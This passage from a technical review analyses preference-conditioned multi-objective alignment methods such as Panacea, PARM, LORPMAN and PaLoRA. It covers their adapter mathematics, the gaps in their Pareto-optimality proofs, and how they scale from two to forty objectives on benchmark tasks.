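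Tchebycheff scalarisation needs an ideal score for each objective. The ideal is zero for objectives based on example answers or preference pairs, because both scores are logarithms of numbers no greater than one. The highest achievable reward is hard to determine, so Zhong and colleagues consider Tchebycheff scalarisation less suitable for objectives based on rewards.

### A 2-by-2 example

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the frozen matrix with the shared directions added is the identity matrix. Objective 1 is brevity, with u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Objective 2 is warmth, with u = (0, 1) and v = (0.8, −0.6). The scale s is 0.5. At full weight, brevity adds 0.3 and 0.4 to the first row, and warmth adds 0.4 and −0.3 to the second.

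| λ (brevity, warmth) | First row of W(λ) | Second row of W(λ) | Output for the input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.3, 0.4 | 0, 1 | (1.7, 1) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.15, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.85 | (1.35, 1.05) |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 0.4, 0.7 | (1, 1.1) |

Every entry in the middle row is the average of the entries above and below it. As a user moves λ from brevity to warmth, the layer's weights move along a straight line.

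### PARM's bilinear adapter

In Panacea, each objective can only make its own direction stronger or weaker. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, let the objectives share directions. They place a small r × r matrix between the two thin matrices of an adapter and divide the result into a shared part and a part that depends on λ:

W(λ) = W₀ + s[B₁M₀A₁ + B₂M(λ)A₂]

M₀ is the same for every user, and a linear layer produces the entries of M(λ) from the preference vector. In effect, each objective has its own small matrix Mᵢ, and M(λ) = λ₁M₁ + … + λₘMₘ.

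Suppose B₂ has two columns and A₂ has two rows. Panacea would pair the first column with the first row for brevity, and the second column with the second row for warmth. PARM's adapter lets both objectives use all four column-row pairings, with positive or negative strength. If shorter answers usually sound colder, the warmth weight could partly cancel a change made by the brevity weight, using the same pairing with the opposite sign. But the formula never multiplies λ₁ by λ₂, so raising the warmth weight by 0.1 adds the same amount to the matrix whatever the brevity weight is.

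Lin and colleagues prove that the r² pairings are linearly independent if B and A both have rank r, and conclude that the bilinear form is more expressive than an ordinary adapter. This adds little for a single preference, because an ordinary adapter of rank r can already represent any update of that rank when B and A are trained. It helps when λ varies while B and A stay fixed, because the update can then change in r² independent directions instead of r.

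Panacea is the special case in which M₀ and M(λ) are diagonal and the diagonal of M(λ) holds the scaled preference weights. Lin and colleagues compared Panacea's adapter with PARM's on helpfulness and harmlessness, using similar parameter counts. Panacea's reached a hypervolume of 101.81 and a mean inner product of 1.62, while PARM's, with rank 4 for each part, reached 113.38 and 2.59. When they gave all eight ranks to the λ-dependent part, PARM's results fell to 104.42 and 2.38, so the shared part matters too.

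They also put their adapter in a second, often smaller model, rather than in the language model that writes the answers. This second model's next-token probabilities adjust those of the frozen main model. They used a 7-billion-parameter model to guide one with 65 billion parameters.

Sharing directions could become a problem with more objectives. At rank 4, M(λ) has 16 entries, but 30 preference weights can vary in 29 independent ways, so at least 13 independent ways of shifting weight between objectives have no effect on any one matrix. Those shifts can still change other matrices, because each has its own linear layer. Rank 6 would give 36 entries and remove this limit for very little extra storage.

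### All of these methods are soups with different training

In every method in this section, a layer's weights are an affine function of λ, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum:

W(λ) = C + λ₁D₁ + … + λₘDₘ

| Method | C, the same for every user | Dᵢ, multiplied by λᵢ | Maximum rank of Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto manifold learning | zero | a full weight matrix | full |
| LORPMAN and PaLoRA | W₀ | sBᵢAᵢ | r |
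| Panacea | W₀ and k shared directions | suₖ₊ᵢvₖ₊ᵢᵀ | 1 |
| PARM | W₀ and the shared part | sB₂MᵢA₂ | rank of the λ-dependent part |

Because the preference weights sum to one, C equals λ₁C + … + λₘC. Substituting this gives

W(λ) = λ₁(C + D₁) + … + λₘ(C + Dₘ)

The layer's weight matrix is C + Dᵢ when λ puts all its weight on objective i, which gives the corner model for that objective. The model for any λ is therefore exactly the average of the m corner models weighted by λ, as in a rewarded soup. A developer could train Panacea on ten objectives, save the ten corner models, delete the adapters and recover every other model by averaging.

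Panacea differs from a soup in how training chooses the corners. A soup's brevity expert is trained only for brevity. Panacea also trains on mixtures of the corners, so its brevity corner is chosen partly for how well it averages with the warmth corner. This may sacrifice a little brevity at the corner for better compromises in between. But if the best weights for λ = (0.5, 0.5) lie far from every straight line between a good brevity model and a good warmth model, training on mixtures will not reach them. A hypernetwork with hidden layers can produce weights that follow a curve instead.

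The scores can change non-linearly with λ even though each layer's weights change linearly. For example, if two successive layers each multiply their input by 1 + λ₁, together they multiply it by 1 at λ₁ = 0, by 2.25 at λ₁ = 0.5 and by 4 at λ₁ = 1. A linear change would give 2.5 at λ₁ = 0.5. A language model has dozens of layers with non-linear steps between them, so a small change in λ can have a large effect in one part of the simplex and almost none in another.

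This equivalence also affects how to read comparisons with soups. For their soup baseline, Zhong and colleagues averaged the experts' left vectors, strengths and right vectors separately, then multiplied the three averages together, instead of averaging the full weights. With two experts at equal weight, each expert's own update enters at one-eighth strength instead of one-half. The other six-eighths come from products that mix the two experts' factors, such as one expert's left vectors with the other's right vectors. The result matches a true soup when all the weight is on one expert, but can be quite different in between unless the experts' factors are nearly the same. Beating this baseline on intermediate preferences therefore wouldn't show that Panacea would beat a soup of full weights.

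### Adapter size and what one direction can do

The table gives the number of trained parameters for one 4,096 × 4,096 layer, leaving out W₀.

| Design | 2 objectives | 10 objectives | 30 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full matrix per objective | 33.6 million | 167.8 million | 503.3 million |
| Rank 4 per objective | 65,536 | 327,680 | 983,040 |
| One direction per objective | 16,384 | 81,920 | 245,760 |
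| Panacea (one direction per objective and eight shared) | 81,929 | 147,465 | 311,305 |
| PARM, with rank 4 for each part | 65,584 | 65,712 | 66,032 |

With thirty objectives, an adapter with one direction per objective has about 1.5% as many parameters as the layer it modifies, and one with rank 4 per objective has about 5.9%. A rank-8 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has nearly 20 million parameters, so Panacea's adapter for thirty objectives would have about 95 million, or 190 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. Rank 4 per objective would take about 600 megabytes.

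Panacea can also serve many users from one copy of the model in memory, because users share W₀ and all the directions and differ only in the m numbers of their preference vectors. A hypernetwork that generates complete models cannot do this. The greater difficulty in adding objectives is that each one needs its own data set or reward model.

It is less clear whether one direction per matrix is enough to express a quality such as honesty. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 224 of these matrices, so each objective gets 224 directions. But the user's weight scales them all in the same proportion, so mild and strong humour use the same adjustments at different strengths. That may work well for verbosity, but honesty could be harder because it may require admitting ignorance in one conversation and correcting a false premise in another.

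Zhong and colleagues argue that the design is feasible because, in a preliminary test, SVD-LoRA performed about as well as tuning all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. It did so with a rank of only 4, which is roughly the number of objectives they had in mind. But that test shows that four directions per matrix can be enough for one training goal, whereas Panacea gives each objective one direction of its own plus eight that all users share.

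Chen and Kwok varied the rank in LORPMAN on the three face tasks. Hypervolume rose from 0.306 at rank 4 to 0.310 at rank 8 and 0.314 at rank 64, then levelled off. The small gains are encouraging for low ranks, but Chen and Kwok did not test rank 1. They also trained their networks from scratch, while Panacea adjusts a model that can already write both humorous and serious text.

The update depends more on the shared directions when preferences are balanced. If Panacea's directions are orthogonal and have unit length, the λ-dependent part of the update has size s when all the weight is on one objective and s/√m when it is spread equally over m objectives. That is 71% of s for two objectives, 32% for ten and 18% for thirty. A user who cares equally about thirty qualities would get a model shaped largely by the eight shared directions, which are the same for every user. Every Panacea experiment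 used eight shared directions and one per objective, so the results do not show whether more objectives need more of either.

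## What the proofs guarantee as objectives are added

In Theorem 4.1 of their paper, Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front, with either linear or Tchebycheff scalarisation, under two assumptions:

- **Fit:** for every λ, the adapted model can reach the highest possible value of the scalarised score.
- **Full policy space:** for any given λ, the models that the adapter can produce include every possible probability distribution over responses.

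m does not appear in either assumption, so if both hold, the guarantee is the same for thirty objectives as for two. Zhong and colleagues describe the assumptions as easy to satisfy. The theorem is only useful for thirty objectives if a real adapter comes close to satisfying them.

### The proof for linear scalarisation

The proof has four steps:

1. Take any two models. A third model could toss a coin before each reply and answer as one or the other. Its behaviour is also a probability distribution over responses, so the full policy space contains it.
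2. The coin-tossing model's average scores lie on the straight line between the other two models' scores. The attainable scores therefore form a convex set, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points.
3. Every point on the edge of a convex set has a line through it (a plane, with three objectives) that leaves the whole set on one side. At a Pareto-optimal point, the slope of that line gives a preference vector under which no other model has a higher weighted sum.
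4. Suppose the trained model falls short of the best weighted sum on a group of preferences with more than zero probability. By the fit assumption, it could do better there, which would raise the average over λ. A model with the highest possible average is therefore optimal for almost every λ.

A small invented example shows why the coin toss matters. Let the ideal score be 10 on both objectives and λ be (0.5, 0.5).

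| Model | Brevity | Warmth | Weighted sum | Tchebycheff value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | −4.5 |
| Even | 5 | 5 | 5 | −2.5 |
| Warm | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | −4.5 |
| Coin toss between Terse and Warm | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | −2.25 |

Without the coin toss, no model dominates another, and the front is concave because Even lies below the straight line from Terse to Warm. The weighted sums of Terse and Warm add up to 11 for every λ, so one of them is always at least 5.5, and Even never has the highest sum. Linear scalarisation picks Terse when brevity has a weight of 0.51 and Warm when it has 0.49, so a user who wants some of both can't get it.

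Adding the coin toss removes Even from the front but leaves it unreachable. Even drops off the front because the coin toss has higher average scores on both objectives. A first-time author may still prefer Even, since half of the coin toss's comments would be as cold as Terse's. The theorem is about average scores, which don't show whether a model is always fairly kind or very kind half the time.

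### Gaps in the proof

The second step is exact only for rewards. Zhong and colleagues also apply it to log-probabilities and the KL penalty, which do not average in this way. If one model gives a humorous reply a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the coin toss gives it 0.5. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69, but the average of the two models' logarithms is −1.20. This error is harmless for objectives based on example answers or penalised rewards, because the coin toss does at least as well as the average and the front still bulges outwards.

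With preference pairs, choosing between two models by coin toss can score below the average of their scores. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives both answers the same probability. One model gives the preferred answer 1% and the rejected answer 0.1%, and another gives them 10% and 90%. Their scores are −0.10 and −2.30, which average −1.20, but the coin toss scores −2.22. Averaging the two models' log-probabilities and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to one gives a score of −0.67. This kind of mixture never scores below the average, and the full policy space contains it too, so the conclusion still holds if it replaces the coin toss.

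When each objective is defined by a collection of example answers, a model could reach the theoretical Pareto front without ever combining two qualities in one answer. Suppose all the collections answer the same prompts. The weighted sum is then the average log-probability on a pooled collection, with a share λᵢ from objective i, and the model that maximises it reproduces the mix of answers in that pool. At λ = (0.5, 0.5), it would write a humorous reply half the time and a philosophical one the other half. With thirty equally weighted objectives, it would pick one of thirty styles at random for each reply.

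The Tchebycheff proof doesn't need a convex front, so it uses only the fit assumption. It relies on a lemma that a model is Pareto optimal if and only if it is best under some λ. The "if" part is too strong. With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights, models that score (6, 6) and (6, 8) tie because their worst gaps are equal, although the second dominates the first. With more objectives, a model can fall short on more scores without changing its worst gap.

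For rewards, the training formula also differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem uses the worst gap between the average scores and the ideal, while in training Zhong and colleagues average the worst gap of each answer. In the example above, the coin toss scores higher than Even under the theorem's formula, −2.25 against −2.5. Even scores higher under the training formula, because every answer from the coin toss has a worst gap of 4.5. The training formula is probably closer to what a user wants, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

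### Are the assumptions easy to satisfy?

Zhong and colleagues justify their assumption of a full policy space by citing the strong representation ability of language models. Taken literally, the assumption fails at the first token of a reply. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 turns an internal vector of 4,096 numbers into scores for 32,000 possible tokens, and Panacea freezes the layer that does this. For a given prompt, the adapter can therefore shift the token scores in at most 4,096 independent ways, too few to cover the set of all distributions over 32,000 tokens, which has 31,999 dimensions.

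The proof needs only enough distributions to make the front convex, not all of them. Still, Lee and colleagues call closure under mixing "an idealization for any single parameterization". A deployed system could get around this by choosing λ at random for each conversation, so that the mixing happens outside the model. This would match the average scores, but few users would want it.

The fit assumption is harder to satisfy because the last step of the proof requires one set of trained parameters that is optimal for every λ at once. The preliminary rank-4 test had only one training goal, so it doesn't show whether this is possible. Panacea's weights for different preferences must also lie on a flat surface with one corner per objective.

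For example, take a model with only two weights, a and b, and two losses:

ℓ₁ = 4(1 − a)² + (1 − b)²  and  ℓ₂ = a² + 4b²

The best weights are (1, 1) when only the first loss matters and (0, 0) when only the second does. For λ = (0.5, 0.5), they are (0.8, 0.2), where both losses are 0.8. The midpoint between the first two settings is (0.5, 0.5), where both losses are 1.25. No straight line passes through all three best settings, so an adapter that is affine in λ can't satisfy the fit assumption here, even though it could reach any one of them.

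If the two losses had the same coefficients, the best weights would move in a straight line and the problem would disappear. Large networks also have many weight settings that behave almost identically, which makes a nearly straight path more plausible. But the requirement becomes stricter as the number of objectives m grows. Thirty objectives form 435 pairs, and the best equal compromise for each pair must lie midway between two of only thirty corners.

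### Theorems that a suitable network exists

A hypernetwork can produce weights that follow a curve, such as the one in the two-weight example. Navon and colleagues prove that this curve is smooth near a given solution. Suppose θ is a stationary point of the weighted loss for some λ, so that λ₁∇ℓ₁ + … + λₘ∇ℓₘ = 0. Suppose also that the Hessian H, the matrix of the weighted loss's second derivatives, has full rank. Then a smooth function gives a stationary point for every preference vector in some neighbourhood of λ. The proof uses the implicit function theorem, which also gives the direction of movement. For a small change dλ, the weights change by

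dθ = −H⁻¹(dλ₁∇ℓ₁ + … + dλₘ∇ℓₘ)

In the two-weight example, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.51, 0.49) raises both a and b by about 0.0064.

The result holds only locally, in a neighbourhood that may be tiny. Outside it, the best model can jump, as it does from Warm to Terse on the concave front. The full-rank condition also fails for ordinary networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output. The loss is therefore flat in that direction, and H does not have full rank unless the developer adds something like weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Low-rank adapters have the same problem, because doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged.

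Navon and colleagues combine smoothness with universal approximation, the theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. They warn that training can stop where the gradients for different preferences cancel in the hypernetwork's parameters, even though the generated models are not optimal. They report that this did not happen in their experiments.

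Chen and Kwok prove a similar theorem for LORPMAN with any number of tasks. Let t(x, λ) be the best outputs for input x and preference λ. If t is continuous and its inputs lie in a closed, bounded region, then for any error ε, there is a ReLU network, with one main set of weights and m low-rank matrices, that stays within ε of t throughout that region.

In Chen and Kwok's proof, each low-rank matrix has a single non-zero entry, which feeds λᵢ into the network as if it were an extra input. The main network does all the approximation. This is essentially the COSMOS construction, which Chen and Kwok criticise for its limited parameter space, so the theorem doesn't show any advantage of adapters over a λ input. The theorem also allows the main network to be as wide and as well trained as necessary, so it doesn't carry over to Panacea, where the main network is a frozen language model. Finally,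 it assumes that the target function t is continuous, which is false on a concave front because the best model jumps as λ changes.

The theorem that Dimitriadis and colleagues prove for PaLoRA has even less to do with m. For any list of T continuous functions, one per task, they show that a network exists with three sets of weights, θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂, such that each function is within ε of the network with weights

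θ₀ + αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

for some α between 0 and 1. However many tasks there are, the formula has two adapters and one mixing number, so its models lie on a line segment. Users with thirty objectives choose from a simplex with 29 dimensions, and the theorem covers none of the trade-offs inside it.

These theorems all show that a suitable function or network exists, but they don't bound how its size grows with m or guarantee that gradient descent will find it.

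### Nearly optimal models

Lee and colleagues assume that one model's weighted score is within ε of the best achievable score for every λ. They note that Panacea's fit assumption is the special case where ε is zero. They prove that such a model is approximately Pareto optimal wherever all weights are positive, and that its worst-case performance is within ε of the best possible, whichever set of preference distributions defines the worst case.

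The same ε is a weaker guarantee with more objectives. If another model is better on objective i and no worse on the rest, its advantage on that objective can be as large as ε/λᵢ. With ε = 0.01 and equal weights, that is 0.02 for two objectives and 0.3 for thirty. With thirty, a user could miss a sizeable improvement in honesty that makes no other objective worse, even though the weighted sum is within 0.01 of its optimum.

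A developer can estimate ε by training separate models for some preferences and measuring how much worse the single model performs on each. Lee and colleagues note that the largest gap found this way is only a lower bound on ε, since the single model may do worse on untested preferences.

Training normally maximises the average score over λ, a weaker goal than being within ε of the best possible score everywhere. If a model's average gap to the best possible score is 0.01, the average gap can be as large as 0.01/p on a group of preferences that makes up a fraction p of the training distribution. Under uniform sampling, preferences that give one objective at least half the weight make up about 2% of the simplex when m is 10, so their average gap could be 0.5. When m is 30, they make up about 6 in 100 million, so the overall average places practically no limit on their gap. Lee and colleagues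 prove a similar lemma and use it to justify training on the preferences that the current model serves worst.

### How many preferences does training need?

If the weights come in steps of 1/k, the number of preference vectors for m objectives is the binomial coefficient C(m + k − 1, k). For ten objectives and steps of 0.25, that is C(13, 4), or 715.

| Step | 2 objectives | 10 objectives | 30 objectives | Degree of polynomial the grid determines |
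|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (corners only) | 2 | 10 | 30 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 55 | 465 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 715 | 40,920 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 92,378 | about 636 million | 10 |

Even with steps of 0.1, the grid for ten objectives has only one weight vector without a zero, the one with ten equal weights. With thirty objectives, the grid needs steps of 1/30 or smaller to include any such vector, and at 1/30 it has about 59 quadrillion points.

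Drawing weights at random avoids the need for a grid, but the draws cluster near the centre of the simplex as objectives are added. With uniform sampling, the largest weight averages 0.75 for two objectives, 0.29 for ten and 0.13 for thirty.

Panacea's extra draws at the corners cover the thirty cases where one objective gets all the weight. But a user who gives honesty 60% of the weight and spreads the rest over the other 29 objectives is still far from every corner and from the centre.

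Dimitriadis and colleagues object to random draws for a different reason. Two consecutive draws near the same corner neglect the other task, and two near opposite corners change the model abruptly. They use several evenly spaced preferences at each step and move them gradually from the centre towards the edges. With two tasks, three or five points cover the line of possible preferences reasonably well. With 30 tasks, the preferences form a 29-dimensional simplex, and that few points would leave nearly all of it unsampled at any one step.

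However, these counts may greatly overstate the difficulty, because a developer needs a fine grid only if the best model can change unpredictably between neighbouring preferences. The last column of the table shows how much smoothness helps. If the best weights are an affine function of λ, the corners determine them everywhere, so thirty points are enough for thirty objectives. If they are a quadratic function of λ, 465 points are enough.

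Noise increases the number of draws needed, but not exponentially in the number of objectives. Suppose one of the network's weights should be exactly affine in λ, and each uniform draw of λ gives a noisy measurement of that weight's best value. With m objectives and n draws, a least-squares fit estimates the value at a corner with a variance of m²/n times the noise variance. Going from two objectives to thirty therefore takes 225 times as many draws for the same accuracy, even though almost none of them lie near a corner. If all the draws were at the corners, it would take 15 times as many.

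There is some theoretical support for a nearly affine relationship. For rewards with a KL penalty, Lee and colleagues give the best unrestricted model for each λ:

π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp[(λ₁r₁ + … + λₘrₘ)/β]

where rᵢ is the reward that answer y gets on objective i. Each λᵢ appears only in the exponent, so the difference between two answers' log-probabilities is exactly affine in λ. The m corner models therefore determine the best model for every other preference: multiply their probabilities for each whole answer, with λᵢ as the power on corner i, and rescale. In this idealised case, a developer would not need to train on a single intermediate preference.

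But the formula describes probabilities of whole answers, and training has to find network weights that produce them. Log-probabilities respond almost linearly to small changes in the weights, so an adapter that is affine in λ should work when tuning is light. Rame and colleagues make a similar argument for rewarded soups. The linear approximation becomes less reliable with heavier tuning.

β largely determines how heavy the tuning is. Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a terse answer or a warm one, and the terse answer scores one point higher on brevity and one point lower on warmth. At λ = (0.6, 0.4), the best model gives the terse answer 73% of the time if β is 0.2, the value Lee and colleagues used, and more than 99.99% of the time if β is 0.02, the value Zhong and colleagues used. Their reward scales differ, so this doesn't compare the two experiments, but it shows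 that a weak penalty can make a gradual trade-off nearly all-or-nothing.

Zhong and colleagues argue that Panacea's error on unseen preferences shrinks as training samples more of them. Theorem 4.1 doesn't give a rate, and thirty objectives could need anything from a few hundred times as many draws as two objectives to hundreds of millions of separate preferences. A developer could get some idea of which is closer by taking a few pairs of objectives, training a model on each pair at equal weights, and comparing it with the parameter average of two models trained on one objective each. If the averaged models do nearly as well, the best parameters probably follow a nearly straight line between the single-objective models.

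## Experiments on small networks with two to forty tasks

Networks that classify small images or predict a few numbers train in minutes or hours, so researchers can try more objectives with them than with a language model. Each objective is normally the loss or accuracy on one task. Experiments with two to seven tasks are common, and Chen and Kwok used up to forty.

### Two tasks

Experiments usually start with the problem of two overlapping digits, which has 120,000 training images. Navon and colleagues compared five separately trained models with 25 models from one hypernetwork. With linear scalarisation, the hypernetwork reached a hypervolume of 2.90 and the separate models 2.85. Extra points can never lower hypervolume, so 25 models have an advantage over five. Navon and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the same preferences for both, on eight data sets with two to seven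 objectives. The hypernetwork was ahead on five and behind on three, by about 3% at most.

They also report that training one hypernetwork is 10 to 50 times faster than training separate models, but the speedup depends on how many models it replaces. On the digits, a hypernetwork takes 12 minutes to train and a single model takes 9, so the hypernetwork is 3.75 times faster than training five models. From their run times, the speedup is about 4 to 5 times for two-task problems with five models and up to 17 times for a seven-task problem with 20 models. It would be about 34 times if the hypernetwork replaced 40 models on that seven-task problem. The speedup is therefore largest when a developer needs many trade-offs, as with dozens of objectives.

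*Improving Pareto Front Learning via Multi-Sample Hypernetworks* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2022) introduces PHN-HVI, which generates 8 or 16 models at each training step instead of one. It updates the hypernetwork to increase the group's combined hypervolume, with a penalty that keeps each model close to its own preference. PHN-HVI had the highest hypervolume on all six of the paper's data sets, but it had an advantage because it trains directly on hypervolume, the measure used to rank the methods.

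Rankings on the digit problem also vary between studies:

| Method | Hoang and colleagues (losses, up to 400 epochs) | Chen and Kwok (accuracies, 10 epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto HyperNetwork | 2.859 (linear), 2.868 (EPO) | 0.900 |
| COSMOS | 2.959 | 0.888 |
| PHN-HVI | 3.012 | 0.906 |
| Pareto manifold learning | not tested | 0.905 |
| LORPMAN | not tested | 0.918 |

COSMOS, which feeds λ to the network as an extra input, outperforms the ordinary hypernetwork in one study but performs worst in the other. The two studies use different scores and very different training times, so small differences on this problem are weak evidence that one construction is better than another.

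In *Scalable Pareto Front Approximation for Deep Multi-Objective Learning* (2021), Ruchte and Grabocka report that COSMOS took only 7% longer to train than a single-objective model on a data set of faces. But it was unreliable when other researchers ran it. Hoang and colleagues could not get it to converge on a text problem with two tasks, predicting a patient's rating of a drug and identifying the patient's condition. On CityScapes, a set of street photographs, Dimitriadis and colleagues report a depth error of 0.0539 for COSMOS and 0.0141 for Pareto manifold learning.

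In its developers' own tests on CityScapes, PaLoRA did slightly better than Pareto manifold learning with far fewer extra parameters. The two tasks were to label every pixel and estimate its distance. PaLoRA scored 71.11 on overlap with the correctly labelled regions and had a depth error of 0.0140, compared with 70.35 and 0.0141 for Pareto manifold learning. PaLoRA's adapters added 4.2% to the network's parameters, while Pareto manifold learning doubled them by adding a second full network.

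Dimitriadis and colleagues also varied the adapters' rank on CityScapes. Labelling scores stayed between 71.44 and 71.64 at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8, with no upward trend. This somewhat supports Panacea's use of a single direction per objective, but here the main network was also learning both tasks.

They also ran a test on the digits in which they gave one task a weight of −1 and the other a weight of 1. Performance fell much more on the task with the negative weight. So with two tasks, each adapter holds information specific to its own task.

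### Three to seven tasks

With three tasks, PaLoRA's advantage over Pareto manifold learning was larger. On NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs, the third task is to predict which way each surface faces. PaLoRA scored 38.27 for labelling, compared with 33.94 for Pareto manifold learning, and was also better on the other two tasks. Its adapters added 6.3% to the parameters, compared with 200% for two more full networks.

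Both overheads are about 2.1% per task, so thirty tasks would add about 63% at the same rank and network size. Adapters add proportionally more to a smaller network. On SARCOS, a robot-arm problem with seven tasks, rank-4 adapters added 62%, but PaLoRA still trained faster than Pareto manifold learning and reached a higher hypervolume.

Each SARCOS task is to predict the torque at one of the arm's seven joints. In Hoang and colleagues' experiments, PHN-HVI reached a hypervolume of 0.949, the ordinary hypernetworks reached 0.932 and 0.934, and COSMOS reached 0.830. Navon and colleagues had reported 0.728 for their EPO hypernetwork, but Hoang and colleagues rescaled the torques, so the two studies' values are not comparable.

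Navon and colleagues also measured how closely each model follows its preference vector, which for EPO means making the weighted losses equal. They divided each weighted loss by the total, measured how far the resulting shares were from equal (using KL divergence), and subtracted the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1. The EPO hypernetwork scored 0.920 on the digits, 0.701 on a fairness problem with three objectives and 0.258 on SARCOS.

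Part of this fall comes from the scale, because the worst possible score is 0.31 for two objectives and −0.95 for seven. But the mismatch also grows as a share of the worst possible mismatch, from 12% on the digits to 38% on SARCOS. On the 20 SARCOS preferences for which Navon and colleagues trained separate EPO models, the hypernetwork followed the user's preferences less closely than those models did, scoring 0.190 against 0.548. However, it produced better models overall, with a hypervolume of 0.728 against 0.637.

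Unfamiliar preferences do not seem to explain the poor match with λ. Navon and colleagues trained another hypernetwork on a fixed grid of preferences and tested it on a second grid, placed as far as possible from the first. Between the first grid and the second, hypervolume fell from 0.7337 to 0.7336 and the match with λ fell from 0.163 to 0.158. The hypernetwork interpolated well between the preferences it had seen, but it followed the preferences on both grids poorly.

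### Twenty and forty tasks

Chen and Kwok built their twenty-task problem from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The classes form 20 groups, such as flowers, fish and vehicles, and each task is to pick the right class from the five in one group. Their forty-task problem uses CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Each task is a yes-or-no question about a face, such as whether the person is smiling, bald or wearing a hat.

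The networks are standard image classifiers, VGG-16 for CIFAR-100 and ResNet-18 for CelebA. The table gives hypervolumes, averaged over three runs, and parameter counts in millions. Census has two tasks, predicting people's age and education. UTKFace is the face data set with three tasks.

| Data set | Tasks | COSMOS | Pareto manifold learning | LORPMAN | Parameters, Pareto manifold learning | Parameters, LORPMAN |
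|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.918 | 0.055 | 0.046 |
| Census | 2 | 0.652 | 0.654 | 0.656 | 0.242 | 0.133 |
| UTKFace | 3 | 0.281 | 0.304 | 0.314 | 33.6 | 24.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 0.00344 | 0.00058 | 0.00887 | 296.5 | 26.4 |
| CelebA | 40 | 0.00783 | 0.00472 | 0.01167 | 453.3 | 96.8 |

LORPMAN's hypervolume is 0.3% to 3% higher than Pareto manifold learning's with two or three tasks, 15 times as high with twenty, and 2.5 times as high with forty. Dimitriadis and colleagues proposed Pareto manifold learning as an improvement on methods such as COSMOS. It does better than COSMOS with two and three tasks but worse with twenty and forty.

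Chen and Kwok attribute the collapse at twenty tasks to slow training, since the method has to train twenty full networks at once. The way it averages the networks probably also contributes. Under plain gradient descent, network i moves by λᵢ times the ordinary step, so the averaged model moves by only λ₁² + … + λₘ² times that step. For the preferences drawn in the CIFAR-100 runs, this factor averages about 7%. LORPMAN's main network receives the full gradient regardless of the number of tasks.

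This slowdown may also explain why the gap is smaller with forty tasks than with twenty. Chen and Kwok used plain stochastic gradient descent on CIFAR-100, which has twenty tasks, but trained on CelebA, which has forty, with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps and so largely cancels the slowdown. The slowdown can't be the whole explanation, because they found that higher learning rates did not fix the problem.

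On CelebA, they also tested two other constructions. A hypernetwork with chunking reached 0.00663 with 36.6 million parameters and did only slightly better, 0.00681, with 92.3 million. Conditioning layers, which scale and shift features according to λ, did better than both, reaching 0.00803 with 11.4 million parameters.

On CelebA, LORPMAN's adapters hold about 85 million parameters, more than seven times as many as the network they adjust. That total matches a rank of 32, the highest of the three ranks that Chen and Kwok tried. The CIFAR-100 total matches a rank of 8, the lower of the two tried there. *HyperPALoRA* describes a hypernetwork that generates a single low-rank adapter to suit the preference vector, which avoids adding an adapter for each task.

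### What a hypervolume of 0.01167 means

Except on UTKFace, the reference point for hypervolume in these tests is zero accuracy on every task, so a single model's hypervolume is the product of its accuracies. A model that is 90% accurate on every task scores 0.81 with two tasks and 0.015 with forty. Small differences in accuracy therefore become large differences in hypervolume as tasks are added.

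Taking the twentieth or fortieth root reverses this. The result is the accuracy that one model would need on every task to match the hypervolume of the whole set:

| Method | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | CelebA, 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto manifold learning | 68.9% | 87.5% |
| Hypernetwork with chunking (larger version) | not tested | 88.3% |
| COSMOS | 75.3% | 88.6% |
| Conditioning layers | not tested | 88.6% |
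| LORPMAN | 79.0% | 89.5% |

LORPMAN still comes first, with a substantial ten-point lead over Pareto manifold learning on CIFAR-100. But on CelebA, its accuracy is only two percentage points higher, even though its hypervolume is 2.5 times as high.

Because hypervolume multiplies accuracies, it also barely reflects how well a method serves users who care much more about some tasks than others. Suppose one CelebA model is 89% accurate on every task, and another is 95% accurate on smiling and 80% on the other 39. The first has about 60 times the hypervolume of the second, although someone who only wants to detect smiles would choose the second. With forty tasks, a method could lose nearly all its specialised models and keep almost the same hypervolume.

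A system that ignored λ could therefore score well. The obvious comparison is an ordinary network trained with equal weights, but Chen and Kwok include such single-solution methods only on CityScapes, which has two tasks. They plot the CIFAR-100 solutions and describe LORPMAN's as diverse and COSMOS's as concentrated in a small region, so λ does change LORPMAN's models. But they don't report whether accuracy on a task rises with that task's weight.

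### A hundred preferences for forty tasks

Chen and Kwok evaluate 11 preference vectors for two tasks, 66 for three and 100 for more than three. They do not say how they choose the 100. If they draw them uniformly, nearly all the vectors would be fairly even mixtures of the tasks. The largest weight would average 18% for twenty tasks and 11% for forty, and the chance that a vector gives at least half the weight to any one of forty tasks would be less than one in ten billion.

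The weights drawn during training were even closer to equal. On both large problems, Chen and Kwok drew them from a Dirichlet distribution with a concentration of 2, which favours the centre of the simplex. With forty tasks, the largest weight averages about 8%, compared with 2.5% for equal weights, and only about one draw in 55,000 gives any task more than a fifth of the weight. LORPMAN therefore had almost no training on the preferences of a user who cares mainly about one task.

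The link between each adapter and its task is also weaker with even draws. The estimate that gave a factor of two for uniform draws now gives a task only 1.5 times as much weight in its own adapter's gradient as each other task has. With forty tasks, that is 3.7% of the total weight.

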